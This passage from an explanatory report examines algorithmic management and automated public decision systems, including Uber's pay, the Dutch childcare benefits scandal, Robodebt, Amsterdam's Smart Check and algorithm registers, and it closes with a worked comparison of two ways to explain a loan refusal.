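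In 2023–24 Uber kept £11.70, before its other costs, for each hour a driver was on a job, up 38% from £8.47 in 2020–22. Unlike the pay figures, these don't appear to be adjusted for inflation. British prices rose by about a fifth or more between the two periods, so the real increase was probably much smaller.

Of 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The researchers couldn't fully explain why. The two groups worked similar hours and had similar experience, although those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

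Binns and colleagues also tested whether old trips could predict what new ones would pay. They used a scale on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model fitted to trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one fitted to trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, which suggests that drivers' old knowledge had become useless. However, a model fitted to trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, so some of the drop may come from changes that Uber made to its files in 2022. By 2024 the previous year's trips predicted pay well again, at least for researchers with pooled records and more than 60 facts about each trip.

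The 258 drivers were volunteers from about 100,000 in Britain, and those with grievances may have been more likely to take part. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed in the same period, so the study can't show how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing.

The BBC had earlier asked Uber about reports that it sometimes took 47% of a fare. Uber replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The unchanged average of 25% supports that reply, but a driver choosing between trips still can't tell when Uber will take half the fare. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers its average cut for the week, but not its cut on each trip.

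### Warehouses, call centres and lorries

Software may time warehouse workers to the second. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over the data it collected from workers' handheld scanners. One measure recorded when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, which might mean carelessness. Others recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and pauses of ten minutes or more. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify very short breaks. Amazon challenged the fine and disputed the findings, arguing that warehouses need such measures for safety, quality and efficiency.

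Software can make people more productive without this sort of pressure. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer introduced a program that suggested replies during chats. Workers with the program solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved most, while the best gained little. The program had learned from the best workers' past chats, so the company in effect passed their skill on to others, and it isn't clear that the best workers got anything in return.

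Scheduling can also improve. In an experiment that Joan Williams, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues reported in 2018, the clothing chain Gap gave staff in some shops more regular hours and an app for swapping shifts. Sales in those shops rose by an estimated 7%. Many chains had instead used scheduling software to change people's hours at short notice as customer numbers changed.

The evidence on safety is more mixed. In December 2017 the United States began to require most long-distance lorries to record driving hours electronically, so that tired drivers couldn't falsify a paper log. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents didn't fall. Drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding, perhaps because they were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

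### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

Drivers from Britain and Portugal took Uber and its rival Ola to court in Amsterdam, where both had their European companies, to find out how the apps managed them. They relied on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and on the right it gives people to see their own data. In March 2021 the district court rejected most of their claims but ordered Ola to explain a system that automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings.

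The drivers appealed and in April 2023 won much more. The appeal court held that Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud by an essentially automated process. It described the part played by Uber's staff as little more than symbolic, though Uber said they had reviewed the cases properly. The court ordered Uber to explain automated decisions such as those on matching and pay, and Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores to allocate work. The companies had argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat, but the court didn't think this justified giving drivers no explanation.

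Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the district court found that the company still hadn't given two drivers an adequate explanation and owed €584,000 in penalties.

The rulings showed that drivers who couldn't see how the software worked could force its owner to disclose something about it. But the drivers needed a campaign group, a union and more than two years of litigation to do so. They won data and explanations, which can support a claim for lost earnings, but no say in how the apps set pay or assign jobs.

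### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to spare workers such lawsuits. It covers companies that organise paid work at a customer's request through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions. It applies to cleaners, carers and translators as well as couriers and drivers.

The EU directive on platform work bars platforms from monitoring private conversations, tracking people who are off duty or predicting whether they will join a union, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Platforms also may not leave dismissals to an algorithm, and they must consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to their automated management systems. The directive also bans processing data about workers' emotional state, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms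 And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). Workers can demand human review of significant decisions and contest them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* explains.

The directive also presumes that a platform employs anyone whose work it directs and controls, unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that automated monitoring and decision-making can help to establish this control, even if the contract calls the worker self-employed. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed.

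Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most didn't. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

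The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so until a country writes it into national law, a courier there usually can't rely on it against a private company. The GDPR still applies in the meantime. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays over a different directive. Laws that are passed late may also be weak. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections for other workers.

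An ordinary warehouse generally falls outside the directive because it doesn't offer its workers' labour to customers through an app. California has gone further in this respect. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that on 30 September 2026 the governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

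### Different prices for the same groceries

Companies can test how much shoppers will pay as well as how little drivers will accept. In September 2025 the American organisations Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union had volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Everyone in a session chose the same shop at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 people took part over five sessions and 193 submitted results complete enough to analyse.

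About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The totals for whole baskets varied by about 7%. The volunteers didn't represent the population, but this hardly weakens the finding that people saw different prices at the same moment. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only five shops.

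The researchers then checked whether age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found no meaningful differences. This fits the company's reply that it assigned prices at random. Such an experiment can be profitable without any personal data. Suppose a shop shows eggs at $3.99 to 100 people and 50 buy them, while 45 of another 100 people buy them at $4.79. The higher price brings in $215.55 instead of $199.50, so the shop learns that it can charge everybody more.

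Random assignment also casts doubt on the most widely reported estimate, that the practice could cost a family about $1,200 a year. The estimate applies the 7% gap between baskets to a year's groceries for four adults. A family would lose that much only if it saw the highest prices all year instead of the lowest, and repeated random tests would probably show it a mix of prices.

Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the report came out, and admitted that they had "missed the mark for some customers". Instacart still lets shops and food brands test different discounts on different people, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The company had earlier said that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide those discounts.

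Several American states and cities have since restricted surveillance pricing, in which an algorithm uses people's personal data to set individual prices for them. Maryland's law, the first by a state, took effect on 1 October 2026. It covers large food shops and grocery delivery services, according to National Law Review's *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026), but exempts loyalty schemes and temporary discounts. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 45 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. Consumer Reports objects that the law sets no standard price, so a shop could set a high price for everyone and call each person's lower price a discount. It also objects that the ban covers prices for individuals but not for narrow groups, such as people over 70 who live alone and far from a competing shop.

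Connecticut followed, and then New Jersey, whose law covers groups as well as individuals. Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* reports that the law also lets shoppers sue, but only from August 2027. New York's legislature passed a ban in June that would cover nearly the whole economy, but the governor had not signed it by late November. In September, Seattle became the first city with a ban.

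New York City's council passed its own personalized pricing law on 12 November, by 44 votes to 5, and the mayor has said he will sign it. The law would require a business that uses personal data to set prices or discounts to tell customers who ask which data it considered and how, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). Uber's drivers had to go to an appeal court to get comparable information about their pay. But these laws cover pricing based on personal data, so they would probably not stop a company from running Instacart's original test, which selected at random the customers who paid $4.79 for the eggs.

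## What happened when governments used algorithms to police benefits

A family on benefits can't switch welfare agencies the way a shopper can switch companies. If the agency wrongly accuses them of fraud, they may lose the money they live on before anybody hears their side. The Dutch and Australian governments did this to very large numbers of people, and inquiries have since published enough to show how. The harm might have come from a model that nobody understood, a simple rule that nobody could challenge, or a policy that ministers and officials chose and defended. Harari mainly fears models that nobody understands, while Pasquale would look for the people who made the rules and kept them secret.

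### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax office pays in advance and checks afterwards. To decide which applications to check, the office used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Unlike the student-grant formula, this model was trained. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. Officials who checked the high-scoring applications could not see what had raised the score.

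Families could also come under suspicion without the model. In 2014 investigators who distrusted a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. The tax office kept a blacklist of about 250,000 possible fraudsters. An anonymous report from an angry neighbour could put someone on it, and nobody could get off the list, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

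The investigations were ruinous because of how the tax office reclaimed benefits. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, the tax office decided they had been entitled to nothing and reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,800 and the mother owed €1,200, but she had receipts for only €1,000. She would have had to repay all €10,800. If the tax office had instead cut her benefit in proportion to the missing €200, she would have repaid €180.

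An official could apply that rule by hand, and even parents who fully understood it could not get it overturned. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that when some of them went to court, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the tax office's position. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law only in October 2019.

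One debt could lead to others. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the Dutch opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a mother from whom the tax office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. The office deducted her debts from her housing and health benefits, and in 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She says she lost her home twice. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm to her three children as well, though it called the family an exceptional case.

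### What the Dutch inquiries found

The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that using second nationality was "unlawful, discriminatory". The tax office should have deleted its second-nationality data in 2014 but still held it on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, records that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021. So the model caused separate harm by sending investigators disproportionately to families with foreign roots.

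The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and a parliamentary inquiry spent two years investigating the causes. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law") blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. Parliament had passed laws that no longer distinguished mistakes from fraud, and its members, along with journalists, had pushed for a tough approach. After budget cuts, agencies had to justify their anti-fraud work with business cases that counted the money they would recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The inquiry also found that the agencies had ignored legal safeguards on data sharing and risk profiling, and concluded that the underlying patterns were still in place.

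The number of families the scandal harmed is uncertain. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a ministerial letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 each. Official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the senate, put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total at over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

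That number may be much too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources closely involved in the assessments. The sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry isn't asking for the money back.

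Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim for the rest, and many are still waiting. In June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on these claims had stalled completely, and that fining the benefits office for lateness no longer worked. A lower court disagreed, Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports. It gave the office 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52 to decide, after which the office would be fined €50 a day, up to €15,000. The government has also opened a simpler online route. By the summer about 2,300 parents were using it, nearly 500 had received an offer and 75 had settled, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller*.

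### Why the court struck down SyRI

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still unfolding, the court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that linked public records to find welfare fraud. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because it gave too little protection for so large an intrusion.

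Much of the judges' reasoning concerned what they could not find out. The state said that SyRI only compared records with fixed indicators and did not learn by itself. But it would not disclose the indicators or the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. The judges said they therefore could not check whether the state's description was correct. The state had used SyRI only in poorer districts, and without the model nobody could rule out that it was selecting people by income or migrant background. The law also didn't require the state to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they might not know there was a report to contest.

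SyRI may well have been as simple as the state claimed, but the court treated the system's secrecy as a sufficient objection regardless of how it worked. The state did not appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases a claimant's benefit each fortnight on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax office knows only what she earned in the year. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a scheme now known as Robodebt, which divided the annual figure by 26, assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight, and billed her for any benefit she would not have been due on that income.

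Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, but loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The real rules were slightly more complicated. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other half.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
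| Her actual wage | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Wage assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on that assumption | None claimed | A$50 |

She received exactly what the law allowed, but averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for A$5,850. Someone who earned the same wage all year would get no false bill. The errors therefore fell on people with casual or seasonal jobs, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

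Before Robodebt, staff usually checked with employers before raising a debt, which limited them to around 20,000 reviews a year. Robodebt removed that step, and by early 2017 the agency was starting about 20,000 reviews a week. *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement*, by theregisterau, describes how recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. This could mean finding payslips from several years earlier.

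Government lawyers advised officials in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful, and in 2017 a tribunal member began setting aside debts that relied on it. The government did not appeal those decisions, but it kept using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about a week before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Prime Minister Albanese quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also found that officials and ministers had knowingly persisted with the scheme and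 that public servants had set out to mislead the Ombudsman, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. It linked several suicides to the debts.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected, with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The broadcaster SBS puts the same settlement at A$1.8 billion, apparently counting debts the government cancelled. In September 2025, after the inquiry uncovered new evidence of misconduct, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. RNZ (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. Late registration for the new payments closed in May 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

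Anyone who can divide by 26 can follow Robodebt's method, so complexity can't explain why the scheme lasted four years. Many recipients knew that their bill was wrong and why, but nobody would act on what they knew.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it began to design Smart Check in 2019. The system would pick out new welfare applications worth investigating. Caseworkers did this by hand, and more than half of the investigations they triggered found nothing wrong. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find more problems, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

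The city's data scientists chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56, and an employee then checked each flag, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register. The city also gave reporters the model and its code. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals.

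Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version. They show why people can look at one model and disagree about whether it is biased:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
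| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, while the last suggests bias against the Dutch. The figures imply that city staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When the groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot give both groups equal figures in every row, so someone has to decide which row to equalize. Amsterdam chose the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The 60% and 47% are suspect because they record the judgment of staff who may have been biased.

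The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to faulty applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from other people, and did the opposite for sound applications. The gap almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

Neither result held up when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of claimants in practice. Raising the threshold would have fixed that,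 but nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. Some of it may have been chance, since there were so few applications.

The project manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 the city official responsible stopped the pilot, after the city had spent about €535,000. Welfare recipients on an advisory council had objected to the project from the start, and wrote in 2022 that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had acted on their comments about which factors the system should use, but built it despite their objection.

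When Amsterdam abandoned the model, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own measurements, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. Zerilli and colleagues object to the double standard of rejecting a biased algorithm while accepting biased human decisions, and a consultant quoted by Pulitzer Center makes the same complaint about Amsterdam. Abandoning the model was still reasonable, because it had failed at the job the city built it for, and the city would have gained nothing by replacing biased caseworkers with a biased model that was no more accurate.

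### Systems still in use, and what might improve them

Other governments still score claimants. France's family benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have taken it to court over discrimination against poor and disabled people. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, French and Danish algorithms treat low income or nationality as a sign of risk. Low income may well predict errors, because people whose earnings change every month have more to report and more chances to make mistakes. But a model that flags these people is finding those who struggle with the rules, and few of them may be dishonest.

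Denmark buys part of its system from a company, NNIT. In an article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty's researchers describe how NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms to the specifications of a Danish benefits body. When they asked NNIT about the contract, it cited confidentiality. Buying algorithms from a company therefore adds a second organisation that can refuse to answer claimants' questions. But the benefits body wrote the specifications, so it could tell the public what it asked for.

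In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination called for a halt to current profiling. In UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), Sennay Ghebreab, one of the commissioners, says that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works, and that random checks do as well or better. The second claim is too strong as a general rule. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks will find about 30 cases, and a model that doubled the rate would find 60. But the agency would still have investigated 940 people whose applications weren't fraudulent. An agency also needs a random sample, chosen without regard to suspicion, to tell how common fraud is and whether its model beats chance.

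Better targeting is possible if officials choose carefully what to look for. Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the American tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not use race to select them. The gap arose mainly among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations, selecting claimants to find the most unpaid tax could have recovered more money without auditing Black claimants at a higher rate. Selecting them to find wrongly claimed credits tended to widen the gap.

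### What did the harm

| | Secrecy | Complexity | Burden of proof | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | Neither parents nor checking officials could see why a score was high | A trained model and a very simple recovery rule | Parents had to prove every payment | Courts upheld the rule until 2019, and claims remain open in 2026 |
| SyRI | The state hid the indicators and did not notify people | Unknown, though the state called it simple | People could not answer a flag they didn't know about | Six years from the law to the ruling |
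| Robodebt | Officials concealed legal doubts, but the sum was easy to work out | Division by 26 | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Four years to stop, ten to the second settlement |
| Smart Check | The city disclosed the model and its code | A trained model built to be readable | Staff had to investigate before refusing anyone | Months |

In the Dutch scandal, the model strongly influenced who suffered, but the size of the debts came from the law and from the officials and judges who applied it. If the tax office had chosen families at random and kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would still have ruined thousands of them, though fewer would have had dual nationality. If it had kept the model but reclaimed benefits in proportion, the mother with €200 in missing receipts would still have faced a discriminatory investigation, but she would have owed only €180.

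Robodebt supports the same conclusion, since it did enormous damage using only arithmetic. These cases therefore support Pasquale's argument better than Harari's. They don't show that complexity is harmless, because none of these governments combined a model that nobody could understand with a harsh rule and no appeal.

Automation still mattered in Australia, because checking with employers had been slow and that slowness had protected people. Once the government dropped the check, it could issue a false debt at almost no cost, while the recipient might need weeks to disprove it. A legislature could reverse this without understanding any model, by requiring an agency to prove a debt from actual records before collecting it. The agency could then use any software to choose whom to check, and it would bear much more of the burden of choosing badly.

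## Whether the public can understand the systems that affect it

Few systems produce results as easy to check as a Robodebt bill. To understand the others, most people depend on journalists, auditors and academics, who rely on what institutions publish and whatever anyone can learn from a trained model.

### What people know

In August and September 2022, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues gave 2,014 American internet users 17 statements about how companies and governments handle data, and asked whether each was true. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023) reports that 77% got nine or fewer right. Most knew that a website can collect information about visitors who haven't given their name. But only 38% knew that an online shop may legally charge people different prices depending on where they are, and fewer than one in five knew that America's main health privacy law doesn't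 stop health apps from selling their users' data.

The test was rather harsh. It counted "don't know" as wrong, so people who admitted their ignorance did worse than people who guessed. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would get nine or fewer right about 69% of the time. Some statements also concerned points of law that few people need to know, such as whether platforms are liable for what their users post. Still, people who have never heard of a practice can't object to it, whether they answer "don't know" or guess.

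Some respondents overestimated the extent of surveillance. 44% said that social media apps listen to conversations through people's phones to choose advertisements, which Turow and colleagues count as false. Turow and colleagues also classed 74% of respondents as "resigned", because they wanted control over what marketers learn about them and believed they had little.

More recent surveys suggest that many people feel the same about AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports that in June 2025, 57% of American adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives. The share who wanted more control had risen from 55% to 61% in a year. Still, 70% thought AI should have at least a small role in searching for benefit fraud. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that about half of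 adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that 10% aren't sure whether they read the AI summaries above search results. These figures cover attitudes and habits, and don't show how much people understand.

To say that the public has lost its understanding implies that it once had more. Since 2009, Turow's group has asked internet users nearly the same question, which is whether a website that has a privacy policy won't share their information without their permission. The correct answer is that it still might. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) reports that the share who got this wrong fell from 73.4% in 2009 to 62.7% in 2015, leaving out people who were unsure. Counting the unsure, roughly 35% got it right in 2015, compared with 44% in the 2022 quiz. The earlier surveys were done by telephone and the 2022 one was mostly online, which may explain some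 of the improvement.

People's sense of how much they understand has moved the other way. Pew's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) found that 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, up from 59% in 2019. Both trends could be real, because people may know more while companies do much more with data. This evidence suggests that Americans have become less confident in their understanding but not less knowledgeable, though it is thin because only one question tests knowledge.

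### What institutions publish

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems an organisation uses. Canada's federal government released its first in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, coding what each disclosed about the system's data, the uncertainty of its results, and the work and judgment of the staff who use it.

The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. The others may not use any AI, or they may not have declared it, and a reader can't tell which. Almost a quarter of the entries didn't specify what data the system used. Few covered how staff learn to interpret the results, and many left out errors and limitations. The register does contain useful facts. For example, a border agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data.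 A journalist could build a story on that, but it wouldn't help a traveller find out why the tool had flagged her.

Das and colleagues studied only the agencies' descriptions of their systems, so an agency may train its staff well but not mention it there. About 86% of the systems are for internal use, and a short description may be enough for a chatbot that answers employees' questions. The omissions matter more for systems that score or sort people.

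Canada has published much more about one of those, which sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The immigration department completed an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long answer. A review by the National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The department doesn't tell officers the rules the software uses to sort applications.

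In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, and the people who wrote them were mostly trying to work out what the government wanted. They compared bank balances, nationalities and waiting times, hoping to find the threshold. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and declared C$1,500 for it. Canada refused him, partly because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The published assessment wouldn't have helped him, since it gives little detail about which facts the tree uses or how it sorts applications.

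But the posts don't show that the software caused this confusion. An officer refused the traveller's application, and nobody can tell from a forum how the software had sorted it. Even if the department had published the whole tree, he would still have needed the officer to tell him how much money would have been enough.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who know the subject could reconstruct a system from a Dutch city's register. The study used Avola, which applies hand-written rules based on welfare law and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. Eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and two campaign groups took part, and six drew maps of how the system and its oversight worked. The campaigners couldn't tell from the register how the software worked in practice, what happened to complaints, or how much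 pressure caseworkers were under to agree with its advice.

The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but it omitted the findings. In the second assessment, which the researchers obtained, the city was asked how it measured errors and answered that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city didn't track an error rate, so it could not have published one. The study was small, and the researchers found nobody whom the city had wrongly refused, but it shows that outsiders can be unable to check even a system made of written rules.

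Registers may still improve how organisations behave. De Troya and colleagues cite research which found that filling one in can prompt an organisation to review its systems and their risks. But this only works if organisations fill them in. Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the government had published only 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It has published more since, but nobody outside government can tell how many records are missing without a full list of the systems in use.

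Companies that build large AI models seem to have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, because the researchers made many of the criteria harder to meet and added new companies. But IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that companies choose much of this secrecy.

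European law lets researchers obtain some data that companies don't volunteer. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society. These data could show how a ranking program affects millions of users, which its code might not. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and X has challenged the fine in court. The Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access.

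### Two ways to explain a refusal

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €100 of monthly income and two points for every year at their current address. It subtracts four points for each existing loan and accepts anyone who scores at least 23. Nora earns €2,200 a month, has lived at her address for one year and has one loan. She scores 20, so the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result. Nora's might read, "With €300 more income you would have been accepted." In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people such explanations, partly because a company can provide them without revealing its model.

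A feature-importance score instead shows how much each fact about Nora raised or lowered her result. It needs somebody to compare her with, and the choice makes a large difference:

| | Nora | Average applicant | Effect on Nora's score | Average young applicant | Effect on Nora's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,200 | €2,600 | −4 | €2,000 | +2 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
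| Existing loans | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Total score | 20 | 32 | −12 | 22 | −2 |

Compared with the average applicant, Nora lost the most points for her short time at her address and none for her loan. Compared with the average young applicant, she lost points only for the loan. Both calculations are correct, so whoever chooses the comparison determines the apparent reason for her rejection. The first comparison is especially misleading about the loan, because without the loan she would have scored 24 and the lender would have accepted her.

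The counterfactual can mislead her too. The lender could just as truthfully have told her to pay off the loan, or to stay at her address for two more years, and it may choose the one that sounds most respectable. The explanation also holds only if nothing else changes. If Nora moves to another city for a job that pays €300 more, she gains three points for income but loses two for her address, and her new score of 21 is still too low. Neither explanation shows whether it is reasonable to refuse people because they have recently moved.

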